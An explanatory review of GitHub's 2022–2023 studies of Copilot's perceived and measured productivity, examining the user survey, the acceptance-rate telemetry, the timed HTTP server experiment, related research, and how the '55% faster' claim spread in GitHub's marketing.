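# GitHub's Copilot studies of perceived and measured developer productivity, 2022 to 2023

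## GitHub Copilot in 2022 and two ways to judge whether it helps

GitHub Copilot is a programming tool that suggests code as a developer types. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned company that hosts software projects, built it on a model from OpenAI. GitHub opened a free test version, called the technical preview, to a limited number of users on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It made Copilot generally available on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year (GitHub, 2022).

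In the months before that release, researchers at GitHub and Microsoft ran two studies of whether Copilot made developers more productive. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, surveyed Copilot users and compared their answers with records of how often they accepted its suggestions. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed two groups of freelance programmers on one task and found that the group with Copilot took 55.8% less time. GitHub's claim that developers code 55% faster with Copilot comes from the second study. Much of the later confusion arose because the two teams used "productivity" in different senses.

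### How the 2022 tool worked

Copilot ran as an extension in the developer's code editor. As Ziegler and colleagues describe it, the extension checked for points where a suggestion might fit, which ruled out the middle of a word, for example. It then built a prompt from the code open in the editor and sent it to Codex, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with further training on public source code. Codex ran on remote servers and returned a prediction of what came next. If the developer had kept typing in the meantime, the extension dropped the request. Otherwise it displayed some or all of the prediction at the cursor. The displayed text, called a completion, could be as long as a whole function. The developer pressed Tab to accept it, pressed Esc to reject it, or kept typing.

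The model received very little of a large project. GitHub (2023) explained in May of that year that the first version drew only on the file the developer was working in. Until a later upgrade, the prompt also left out everything after the cursor. Models fast enough for the job could process about 6,000 characters at a time, perhaps 150 lines of ordinary code. A short, self-contained program fits in that space, but a codebase with conventions spread over hundreds of files does not.

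Both studies finished collecting data before the upgrade, so they describe an early and weaker version of Copilot. In early 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a better Codex model and the use of code after the cursor, and reported that Copilot was producing 46% of its users' code on average, up from 27% at the June 2022 release. The current product differs far more from the 2022 tool, which only proposed the next stretch of code to a person who was writing the program. In October 2026, a user could describe a goal to Copilot and, according to GitHub (2026), it would run as many agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) as the job needed and return the results for review.

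### Who ran the studies

The survey paper had eight authors, all of whom worked for GitHub. The experiment had four: Sida Peng of Microsoft Research, Eirini Kalliamvakou and Peter Cihon of GitHub, and Mert Demirer of the MIT Sloan School of Management. Demirer was the only author on either paper whose employer had no stake in Copilot. Kalliamvakou worked on both studies and wrote the company blog post that presented their results to the public.

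Both studies came close to Copilot's commercial launch on 21 June 2022. The survey paper appeared at a symposium on 13 June, and the experiment ended on 20 June. The experiment's closing questionnaire included a question about price.

A company's interest in the results is more likely to affect its choice of questions, task and headline figure than its calculations, so those choices deserve more suspicion. Ziegler and colleagues put their productivity scores and usage data online for anyone to reanalyse, and they openly discuss the weaknesses of their method. Peng and colleagues assigned programmers to groups at random and used automatic tests to decide when a task was complete, which left the researchers little room to influence the result.

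### Perceived and measured productivity

Perceived productivity is how productive developers say they are with a tool. Measured productivity is the effect researchers find by timing or counting work.

Developers who are asked whether a tool helps can draw on weeks of work on real projects, and they can report things that timing doesn't measure, such as mental fatigue or the tedium of repeatedly looking up the same library. But they have no record of how long that work would have taken without the tool, so they have to guess, and they may overestimate its benefit if it makes work more pleasant. Surveys of users also leave out people who tried the tool and gave up on it. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that what users perceive is "not necessarily actual productivity".

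Timing has different faults. It needs a task that has a clear start and finish and is the same for everyone, and Ziegler and colleagues fairly object that such tasks may not represent developers' daily work. Timing also ends once the code passes its tests, so it misses problems that may appear later, such as a security hole or code that a colleague struggles to maintain. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine code quality. Counting output doesn't solve this problem, since a developer can write many lines of bad code.

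GitHub's answer was to look at several things at once. In 2021 researchers at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria had published SPACE, a framework that divides developer productivity into five dimensions:

- Satisfaction and well-being: how content and healthy developers are in their work.
- Performance: what the work achieves, for example software that runs reliably.
- Activity: counts of actions, such as code reviews completed.
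- Communication and collaboration: how well people share knowledge and work together.
- Efficiency and flow: progress with few interruptions or delays.

GitHub's *Measuring enterprise developer productivity* (2021) warns against drawing conclusions from any single measure and recommends using at least three of the five dimensions.

GitHub applied the same thinking to Copilot. In GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post, Kalliamvakou explained why the company asked about more than speed. There was little agreement on the right metric for productivity, and developers in an earlier GitHub study had described a productive day as similar to a good day, one when they stayed focused, made progress and felt good at the end. Other research had found that satisfied developers perform better. On this view, a tool that takes over the boring parts of programming could be worth having even if it saved no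 time.

That argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with a product to sell, because every added dimension is another way for the product to do well. One person's answers to questions about satisfaction, flow and speed may also reflect the same general impression several times. Ziegler and colleagues partly guarded against this. They asked about four of the five dimensions, leaving out activity because direct measurement captures it better than self-report, and they compared the answers with telemetry, the usage data that Copilot records automatically.

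### What the statistics can establish

The survey relies on correlation, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. Statisticians commonly express it as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Correlation does not show that one quantity causes the other. For example, enthusiasm might lead a developer both to accept more completions and to report higher productivity.

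The experiment was a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the tool. This makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including skill and enthusiasm, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance is good evidence of the tool's effect.

Any estimate from a limited number of people is uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain. It is a range of values around the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. A wide interval means the estimate is imprecise.

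### Why half the time means twice the speed

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without Copilot and 30 minutes with it. The same result can be reported in three ways. The time reduction is 50%. The speed ratio, the time without Copilot divided by the time with it, is 60/30, or 2. Output per hour rises by 100%, because a developer who used to finish one such task an hour now finishes two.

If *r* is the time reduction written as a fraction, the speed ratio is 1/(1 − *r*). For small effects, the percentage reduction in time is close to the percentage rise in hourly output (5% less time means about 5.3% more output), but the gap grows quickly. Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 45 reduces the time by 25% and raises hourly output by 33%. Cutting it from 60 minutes to 15 reduces the time by 75% and raises hourly output by 300%.

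"50% faster" can mean that an hour's task now takes 30 minutes, or that speed has risen by half, in which case the task takes 40 minutes. Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% reduction in time but also call it a 55.8% increase in productivity. If productivity means output per hour, this understates the increase, which is about 126%, because 1/(1 − 0.558) is roughly 2.26.

Output doubles only for the hours spent on that kind of task. A developer who spends two hours of an eight-hour day on such tasks, and halves that time, saves one hour, or 12.5% of the day.

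### A study in which the two measures parted

A small experiment from outside GitHub shows how much liking a tool can differ from saving time with it. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, recruited 24 people through the mailing lists of two research universities. (Ziegler and colleagues, who cite the study, give the number as 25.) All but one were students, though most had at least two years of programming experience. Each participant did one short Python task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, the editor's standard completion tool, which predicts one word or symbol at a time. The three possible tasks were removing columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page, and drawing a chart. The researchers randomised the order of tasks and tools, set a limit of 20 minutes per task, and allowed internet searches.

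Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 called it more helpful. On a seven-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 on average, compared with 4.45 for IntelliSense.

The evidence from task times was much weaker. Completed tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. The p-value was 0.53, so if the tools were equally fast, about half of such studies would show a difference at least this large by chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from Copilot being more than two minutes slower to more than four minutes faster. The study was too small to detect anything short of a large saving, so its result does not rule out that Copilot saves time.

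Even the one-minute advantage overstates Copilot's benefit, because the averages leave out participants who ran out of time. This happened five times with Copilot and twice with IntelliSense, a difference that could also be due to chance. If each failure is counted as a full 20 minutes, both averages are between 11 and 12 minutes and the gap nearly disappears.

Session recordings show that Copilot produced nearly the whole solution at once in four cases, but three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code that the participant could not repair. One participant, working on the web page task, accepted Copilot's suggestion to find the links with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). A different method would have suited the job better, and the participant was still trying to fix the expression when the 20 minutes ran out. Vaithilingam and colleagues think a plausible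 explanation for the lack of a significant difference in completion time is that Copilot delivers code sooner than a web search does, but debugging then uses up the time saved. They also describe an earlier trial of a different code generator, with 31 participants, which likewise found no significant difference in completion time, although most of those users were neutral or only mildly positive about the tool.

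Ziegler and colleagues use the Vaithilingam study for two opposing purposes. In their introduction, they cite it to support the view that completion times capture only part of a tool's benefit, which is a reason to ask developers directly. Later, when discussing the weaknesses of their own method, they cite it as a warning that developers can be enthusiastic about a tool that has not measurably sped them up. Both uses are legitimate because the participants reported on more than one thing. Many valued having a starting point instead of a blank file, and they are the best judges of that. Seven also said that Copilot can save time, but the recorded times did not support this.

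## Perceived productivity: the 2022 user survey and the acceptance rate

The students in the Vaithilingam study judged Copilot on one short task, whereas Ziegler and colleagues surveyed people who had been using it in their own work. They then searched the telemetry for anything that users who felt more productive did differently, hoping to find a measure that GitHub could collect automatically and that would track how useful people found the tool.

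### The survey

Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 members of the technical preview who had agreed to receive messages from GitHub. Between 10 February and 6 March 2022, they received 2,047 responses that they could match to four weeks of telemetry, about 12% of the people emailed. Their introduction gives a different number, 2,631, without explaining the difference. Probably 2,631 people answered and the researchers could not find telemetry for 584 of them. The main correlation covers 1,780 people, apparently because some respondents skipped the productivity statements and nine had seen no completions.

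Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The others covered topics such as speed, frustration, mental effort, learning and code quality. Early in the analysis, the researchers noticed that answers about different dimensions of the SPACE framework were correlated, so they averaged all twelve ratings into one score, which they call a rough proxy for productivity.

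The overlap could mean that Copilot helped people in many ways, or only that each person had one general impression of it. Because all twelve statements were favourable to Copilot, anyone inclined to agree with survey statements would get a high score.

### The average user's four weeks

The telemetry recorded what happened to each completion, starting with the "opportunity", a point at which the software judged that a suggestion might fit. These are the averages per respondent:

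| Event | Average over four weeks | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for a completion | 13,085 | |
| Completion shown | 1,872 | 14% |
| Completion accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Still unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Still unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 73% |

The acceptance rate was 27%, and 48% of accepted completions (241 out of 504) were unchanged after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues also counted completions as "mostly unchanged" if the edits amounted to less than a third of the text, and 76% of accepted completions met that looser test after ten minutes. Accepted completions averaged about 50 characters, roughly one line of code.

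Use varied enormously. The median respondent accepted 293 completions in the four weeks and the heaviest user accepted 5,851.

### A weak correlation, and a surprise about persistence

Of all the measures the researchers tried, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. A correlation of that size among 1,780 people is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. A straight-line relationship with the acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores (0.24 squared). The paper's regression figures imply that a user whose acceptance rate was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average scored only about 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale.

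The acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the perceived productivity score, but only by a small margin. Acceptances per hour correlated with the score at 0.21, and accepted characters per hour at 0.16. Ziegler and colleagues recommend combining several measures for a fuller picture, but adding a second one to the acceptance rate barely improved the prediction.

The researchers had collected the persistence data because a developer who accepts a completion and later deletes it wastes time both reading and removing it. To their surprise, the persistence rate was barely related to how productive developers felt. The correlation was 0.06 for completions still unchanged after 30 seconds and zero for those unchanged after ten minutes.

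The researchers' explanation is that programming involves more than typing. A rough draft that a developer can rework may be more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. They also suspect that, after a while, developers think of an accepted completion as part of their code and no longer connect later changes with Copilot.

Both ideas are plausible, and the first is consistent with the Vaithilingam study, in which some participants valued having a starting point. But the data fit a less flattering explanation equally well. Developers may feel they are making progress when they accept a completion, whether or not the code is good, and then forget the time they spend repairing it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured how long the repairs took or whether the finished code worked.

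Acceptance also varied with factors other than suggestion quality. Users accepted about 28% of completions in JavaScript and 29% in Python, but only 23% in TypeScript. Among users in the United States, the rate was 23.5% at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% in working hours. The researchers found that the day itself had little effect, and that whether the developer usually worked then mattered more. People who normally programmed on weekdays accepted fewer completions than usual when they worked at a weekend.

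### Why the telemetry does not confirm the users' judgement

Everyone in the survey used Copilot, so there was no comparison group without it. The correlation shows only that people who accepted a larger share of completions tended to rate the tool more highly. It doesn't measure the size of the benefit. If every respondent had overestimated Copilot's help by the same amount, all the scores would have been too high, but the correlation would still have been 0.24. The same correlation could have appeared even if Copilot had slowed everyone down.

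The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts, because its members had signed up for a test version, kept using it and answered an email about it. A small sign of this in the paper is that respondents accepted slightly more completions than Copilot users as a whole, whatever the programming language.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say they could investigate only correlation, and note that a developer who accepted 80% of completions by accident because of a faulty Tab key would probably not be especially productive. They also warn that tuning Copilot to raise the overall acceptance rate could favour the most popular programming languages at the expense of the rest.

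The researchers give an example of how the acceptance rate could rise without helping developers. Suppose a developer sees ten completions and accepts three, for an acceptance rate of 30%. If Copilot split each completion in half and offered the second half only after the developer accepted the first, the developer would accept six halves and reject seven. The rate would rise to 6 out of 13, or 46%, for the same code. The researchers therefore recommend the acceptance rate for jobs such as comparing small changes to the model, but advise against using it as the sole criterion of quality.

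In *The road to better completions* (2025), GitHub explained that it had originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also aims for more characters that users accept and keep. An early version of the model trained for this target produced overlong completions padded with comments. Yet GitHub had earlier found that persistence, or how much accepted text users keep, was almost unrelated to how productive they felt.

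### GitHub's account for the public

In a July 2022 blog post about the survey, GitHub wrote in a heading that using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity". The study could not have found this, because everyone in it used Copilot. GitHub also wrote of a "strong connection" between users' answers and its usage data, while the paper stresses how much variation the acceptance rate leaves unexplained. GitHub described the respondents as based in the United States, but the paper mentions that restriction only for the time-of-week analysis.

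The post accurately reported the finding about reworked suggestions and said plainly that the team had asked people how productive they felt. A careful reader could have worked out what kind of study it was from the text, but not from the headings.

The best-known survey figures come from GitHub's September post. More than 90% of respondents agreed that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, especially repetitive ones. Of the respondents, 87% said Copilot saved them mental effort on repetitive work and 73% said it helped them stay in the flow. Between 60% and 75% agreed with the statements about feeling more fulfilled, feeling less frustrated and being able to focus on more satisfying work. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports from the same survey that 88% felt more productive and 77% spent less time searching for information.

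These percentages show how many people reported a benefit, not how large it was. A developer who thought Copilot saved five minutes a day and one who thought it saved two hours could both agree that they finished tasks faster. GitHub also checked the answers about speed with the timed experiment described in the same post.

### From accepted suggestions to $1.5 trillion

Less than a year later, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) based an economic forecast on the acceptance rate. *Sea Change in Software Development* analysed telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users and estimated that AI coding tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030. Thomas Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive, Marco Iansiti was at Harvard Business School and the firm Keystone.AI, and Greg Richards was also at Keystone.AI.

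Their telemetry showed that users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions, but it did not include a measure of productivity. The authors cite the survey by Ziegler and colleagues as grounds for treating acceptance as an indicator of productivity, and describe the correlation it found as strong. Later in the paper, they treat the 30% as the share of developers' code that Copilot contributes, and then as a 30% gain in productivity. They apply this gain to a projected 45 million developers in 2030 and arrive at 15 million extra "effective developers", though 30% of 45 million is 13.5 million. They value each extra developer at about $100,000 of GDP, a figure they derive from a consultancy's forecast of skill shortages across the whole economy.

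The first substitution is a mistake. A developer who sees ten one-line suggestions, accepts three and types another 97 lines has an acceptance rate of 30% but gets only 3% of the code from Copilot. GitHub estimated Copilot's share of its users' code separately, and by early 2023 the estimate was 46%, so there was no need to infer the share from the acceptance rate.

The second substitution is no more valid than the first. A 30% gain in writing code would be a much smaller gain overall, because writing code is only part of a developer's week. Developers also have to check the suggestions they accept.

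Dohmke and colleagues call their 30% figure conservative because the Australian bank Westpac had reported a gain of 46% and the timed experiment had found one of 55%. This is a stronger argument than the one based on the acceptance rate. But if those results justify the 30%, the records of nearly a million users provide a convenient number for the forecast but no evidence for it.

The paper also reports that the acceptance rate rose the longer people used Copilot, and interprets this as a growing productivity benefit. The pattern held after allowing for fixed differences between individuals, so unimpressed users dropping out doesn't fully explain it. The rise could also reflect GitHub's improvements to the product during this period, or users checking suggestions less carefully as they came to trust the tool.

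### Do beginners gain more, or accept more?

Dohmke and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers benefit most. They divided users into fifths by their GitHub activity before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active fifth 26.2%. But GitHub activity is a poor measure of experience, since a veteran whose employer keeps its code elsewhere would count as a beginner. Even among real beginners, a higher acceptance rate could mean that they get more help or that they spot fewer mistakes.

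The 2024 version of the Ziegler paper, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* as *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, also covers experience. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) says the paper found that less experienced developers reported the greatest productivity gains from Copilot. It raises the same two possibilities, that novices really do benefit most or that they are not critical enough of the tool's suggestions.

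O'Brien and colleagues at American universities adapted the Copilot questionnaire for 868 scientists who program, most of whom preferred general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Perceived productivity was higher among inexperienced programmers and among those who made little use of safeguards such as testing and code review. Its strongest predictor was the number of lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once. Part of that link may come from the questionnaire, because one of its nine statements was about producing more lines of code. The result still fits the researchers' suggestion that these scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate, with little regard for whether anyone has checked it.

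*The Widening Gap* (2024) observed novice programmers as they solved a problem with Copilot and ChatGPT. Three students who worked without difficulty each accepted about 30% of Copilot's suggestions, and those suggestions were exactly what they needed. The students who struggled accepted suggestions at a similar rate on average. One of them accepted a line that set up a fixed handful of variables, then wrote a program that handled exactly four numbers, although the task called for a list of any length. The program passed 1 of 25 tests. The student eventually got a working program by following ChatGPT's code, and said afterwards that Copilot had been helpful, if sometimes confusing.

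## Measured productivity: the timed HTTP server experiment

Peng and colleagues hired programmers for a single task, randomly assigned some of them to work with Copilot, and timed them all. The programmers without Copilot served as the comparison group that the survey lacked.

### Recruitment and pay

The experiment ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022. The researchers advertised for experienced JavaScript engineers on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers by the job. They sent 166 offers, and 95 people accepted. After the freelancers signed a contract, the researchers randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it.

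The advertisement named Copilot, linked to its website and explained that participants might or might not get its help. Participants therefore knew which tool the researchers were studying, and later knew which group they were in. A drug trial can hide group assignment with a placebo, but this experiment couldn't because Copilot visibly writes code. People who had hoped to try Copilot and didn't get it may have worked with less enthusiasm, or they may have tried harder to keep up.

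Participants who finished within 30 minutes earned $160. Pay fell with each further half-hour to $120, $80, $50 and $30, and was $20 for anyone who took more than 150 minutes. People who never finished would get less. The advertisement told applicants to expect the work to take about an hour at most, which was far too optimistic.

Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan. Most had at least a four-year degree. On average, they had six years of coding experience and reported coding for nine hours each working day. Their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year, so the top payment was worth roughly two to four days' earnings and gave them good reason to work quickly.

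### The task

HTTP is the set of rules web browsers and websites follow to exchange messages. To open a page, a browser sends a short text request for a file such as index.html. An HTTP server is the program that reads the request and sends back a three-digit status code and, if the request succeeds, the file.

Participants wrote a simplified HTTP server, which the instructions called a "toy". It had to take a request as text and return the right reply as text, but it did not need to handle real network traffic. The reply was 200 with the file's contents if the requested file existed, 404 if it didn't, 400 if the request was invalid, and 405 if the request used any method other than GET, which fetches a file.

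The researchers ran the task through GitHub Classroom, a service that teachers use to set and mark programming exercises. Each participant received a private repository, a project folder with a record of every change. The repository contained the instructions, some skeleton code and twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not alter. They could submit as often as they liked, and GitHub Classroom ran the tests each time. The researchers measured completion time from the creation of the repository to the first submission that passed all twelve tests.

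The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video and received installation instructions. Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow, so the experiment compared Copilot plus the web with the web alone.

The instructions were a comment at the top of a JavaScript file. This placement suited Copilot, which could read only a short stretch of the open file, because participants who started writing below the comment were sending it a complete description of the program.

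### The result

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average, and those without it took 160.89 minutes. On average, the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, or was 2.26 times as fast.

The p-value of 0.0017 is strong evidence that Copilot saved these participants time on this task, but the amount is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%. With the control group at 161 minutes, those limits correspond to 127 and 18 minutes with Copilot, or about 1.3 and 9 times as fast.

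The interval is wide because developers' times varied so much. The p-value implies a standard deviation within the groups of about 115 minutes, more than the Copilot group's average time. Even this interval may be too narrow. It is symmetrical around 55%, which suggests that the researchers calculated the uncertainty in minutes and then divided by the control group's average as if they knew that average exactly.

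A trial of almost the same size at Google produced a much smaller estimate. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested three AI features with 96 of the company's engineers on a complex task of the kind found in large companies. Their best estimate was that the features reduced the time taken by about 21%, also with a large confidence interval. This does not refute the Copilot result, because the tools, people and tasks were all different, and 21% is at the bottom of the Copilot experiment's confidence interval.

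Copilot did not clearly affect whether people finished the task. With it, 78% finished (35 of 45), compared with 70% without it (35 of 50). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points in favour of the control group to 25 in favour of Copilot. When GitHub announced the results in September 2022, it listed the higher completion rate as a finding and did not mention that chance could explain it.

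### What could have distorted the estimate

The average times leave out the 25 people who accepted the job but did not finish, 10 from the Copilot group and 15 from the control group. The people who finished may therefore have differed between the groups, even though random assignment made the full groups similar.

If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the Copilot average includes slow people whose counterparts are missing from the control average, and the true saving is larger than 55.8%. If Copilot's code confused some people into giving up, the Copilot average is missing its slowest cases, and the true saving is smaller. Nobody knows how long the 25 people who didn't finish would have taken, so the table shows how the result changes if each is assigned an invented time of either 71 minutes (the average with Copilot) or 300 minutes.

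| Time assumed for the 10 non-finishers with Copilot | Time assumed for the 15 non-finishers without it | Resulting time reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 300 minutes | 40% |
| 71 minutes | 300 minutes | 65% |
| 300 minutes | 71 minutes | 9% |

The 9% case is far-fetched because it assumes the control group's non-finishers were much faster than the people who finished. The 40% case is easier to believe. If the non-finishers in both groups were simply slow, Copilot still saved a lot of time, but less than the published percentage.

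Breaks are another problem, because the researchers' timings included them. If both groups took breaks of equal length, the measured time reduction would be too low. Subtracting 20 minutes from both averages, for example, raises it to 64%. But the pay scale probably had the opposite effect. After 150 minutes, participants earned $20 however long they took, so they no longer had a financial reason to hurry or put off a break. The control group's average was past that point, and extra idle time among its slowest members would exaggerate Copilot's benefit.

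Four participants, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results hold without these four, but they do not give the recalculated figure. Since the four took more than 300 minutes each, the other 31 control participants averaged no more than 143 minutes, which puts the time reduction without them at 50% or less. If the four averaged 400 minutes, the reduction would be 45%.

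Whether to exclude the slow participants depends on why they were slow. If they had stopped to do something else, including them inflates the estimate of Copilot's benefit. If they were struggling with the server, Copilot might have helped them, and excluding them would hide part of that benefit.

The experiment probably understated Copilot's benefit because five people in the Copilot group, according to telemetry, had not completed the sign-up and started the task without the tool. Keeping them in their assigned group is good practice, since removing people after randomisation can make the groups differ, but it dilutes the measured effect. In the extreme case where all five finished and took as long as the average control participant, the other 30 finishers averaged 56 minutes, 65% less than the control group's average.

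The experiment also did not measure the quality of the code. A carelessly written server might, for instance, let a visitor request files from outside the folder it is supposed to share, and the instructions did not mention this danger. Peng and colleagues note that Copilot could improve quality by suggesting better code than the programmer would write, or reduce it if the programmer pays less attention. The experiment could therefore have understated or overstated the time saved once later repairs are counted. In September 2022 GitHub wrote that it was examining the data it had already collected for possible effects on quality, but the paper published the following February left the question open.

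Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) rated the Copilot experiment as having a high overall risk of bias. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, they combined the results of 14 productivity studies and assessed each one with a standard checklist for bias. All seven laboratory studies in the productivity analysis received the same rating. Common faults across all the studies they reviewed included departures from the assigned treatment and a lack of preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before the study begins).

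Maier and colleagues expressed effects in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different measures. The average effect was 0.50 for results with a higher risk of bias and 0.08 for those with a lower risk, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Seven of the ten higher-risk results came from laboratories, where the tasks were also simpler, so their larger average could reflect easier tasks rather than weak methods, and it does not establish that weak methods inflated the Copilot result. The 90-minute gap in the Copilot experiment is about 0.8 standard deviations, close to the laboratory average of 0.73.

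### What participants thought Copilot had done for them

After the task, the researchers asked the Copilot group to estimate how much Copilot had sped them up. The control group watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much Copilot would have sped them up. The average answer in both groups was 35%. Peng and colleagues describe this as a 35% increase in productivity and call it an underestimate, because the measured figure was 55.8%.

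Taken literally, a 35% increase in productivity means 35% more output per hour, so it cannot be compared directly with a 55.8% reduction in time. The table shows the measured result and both possible meanings of the participants' answer in the same three units.

| | Time reduction | Speed ratio | Rise in hourly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | 55.8% | 2.26 | 126% |
| "35%" meaning more output per hour | 26% | 1.35 | 35% |
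| "35%" meaning less time | 35% | 1.54 | 54% |

This loose use of "speedup" is common. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for a percentage change in time, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language" because "speedup" refers to a rate.

If the Copilot group's answer of 35% is read literally, as an increase in productivity, a task they finished in 71 minutes would have taken 96 minutes without the tool, a saving of about 25 minutes. The control group took 161 minutes, so the measured saving was 90. If participants meant 35% less time, their estimate works out to a saving of 38 minutes. These conversions are approximate, since an average of individual percentages need not match the percentage change in average times. Participants underestimated the benefit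 under either meaning, and under the literal one they did so by much more than the paper's comparison of 35% with 55.8% suggests.

The advertisement may have contributed to this. It led people to expect about an hour's work, and the average Copilot user took slightly longer. A Copilot user could easily conclude that the tool had not saved much time, without knowing that people in the other group needed well over two hours.

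Oddly, people who had only watched a one-minute video gave the same average answer, 35%, as people who had just used the tool. The match could be a coincidence, or the Copilot group's answers could have reflected their expectations of such a tool more than their experience during the task. Either way, the 35% is poor evidence of Copilot's actual effect.

The researchers also asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 in the Copilot group and $16.91 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Peng and colleagues treat the answers as an upper limit on what people would pay, and the difference as indirect evidence that Copilot had helped.

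That is a reasonable reading, but nobody had to spend any money. The two groups had also guessed the same productivity gain, so a stronger belief in Copilot's speed does not explain why its users named a higher price. Perhaps they enjoyed using it, or felt surer of what it could do. They had also probably earned more from the experiment, since finishing in the Copilot group's average time paid $80 and finishing in the control group's average time paid $20. Someone who has just earned a bonus with a tool may value it more than someone who would use it on a fixed salary.

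### Who seemed to gain most

No participant did the task both with and without Copilot, so the researchers could not observe how much time it saved any one person. To look for differences between types of people, they transformed each participant's time. In the simplest form of this method, with groups of equal size, every time is doubled and the control participants' times are made negative. The group averages of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it become 142 and −322, which average to −90 minutes, the difference between the groups. The researchers then estimated how the transformed times varied with eight personal characteristics, assuming straight-line relationships.

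Three of the characteristics stood out:

- Daily coding: each extra hour of coding per day went with about 12 more minutes saved (p = 0.017).
- Age: people aged 25 to 44 saved about 75 minutes more than others (p = 0.030).
- Experience: each extra year of programming went with about 8 fewer minutes saved (p = 0.063).

The estimates for employment, income, education and preferred programming language were too uncertain to show any difference.

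These findings come from about 70 people whose times varied enormously. The study also tested eight characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would still be about one in three. A strict correction for eight tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and none of the three results meets it.

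The result for experience misses even the usual threshold for statistical significance, yet Peng and colleagues use it to suggest that tools like Copilot could help people move into software careers. Their estimate is that the time saved shrinks by 8 minutes with each year of experience, which, taken at face value, would leave no saving for someone with about 17 years' experience. But a rough 95% interval for that figure runs from just below zero to 17 minutes a year, so experience might make no difference. The researchers also write that "older" developers benefited more, but the developers they describe were aged 25 to 44.

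*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a later study with far more developers, also leaves the matter unsettled. The team, which included Peng, analysed experiments in which three companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot. Only the Microsoft data allowed a comparison by length of service. Using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) by an estimated 39% among developers who had joined more recently and 13% among longer-serving developers. The difference is in the same direction as in the Upwork experiment, but it too could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and developers who had recently joined Microsoft may already have had decades of programming experience.

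In the same data, the newer developers accepted 25.4% of Copilot's suggestions and the longer-serving ones 24.3%. If the threefold difference in their gains is real, acceptance rates would have given little indication of which group benefited more.

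## The claim that developers code 55% faster, and METR's contrary result

GitHub first described the timed experiment in September 2022. It specified that developers with Copilot had finished one task, an HTTP server in JavaScript, 55% faster than those without it, and gave both groups' average times and the confidence interval. Within six months, the company's marketing included only the 55% figure.

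### From one task to a million users

In December 2022, when it began selling a business version of Copilot, GitHub wrote that its research had found that Copilot "helps people code 55% faster". It no longer mentioned that the figure came from a test in which developers wrote a server. GitHub (2023) went further in February, writing that Copilot had transformed productivity for more than a million people, "helping developers code up to 55% faster". In March, GitHub (2023) wrote that developers with Copilot "write code up to 55% faster and report feeling 75% more fulfilled". The 75% was a share of the survey's respondents, not the amount by which their fulfilment rose.

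The words "up to" are also wrong. The 55% was a difference between two averages, but "up to" presents it as the most that anyone could gain. The experiment could not have found such a maximum, because it did not measure how much time any individual saved. The phrase also makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since a developer who saves 5%, or nothing, still falls within "up to 55%".

Applying the experiment's result to a million users assumes that building the server resembled the users' ordinary work, that the freelancers resembled the users, and that finishing a task sooner is the same as being more productive.

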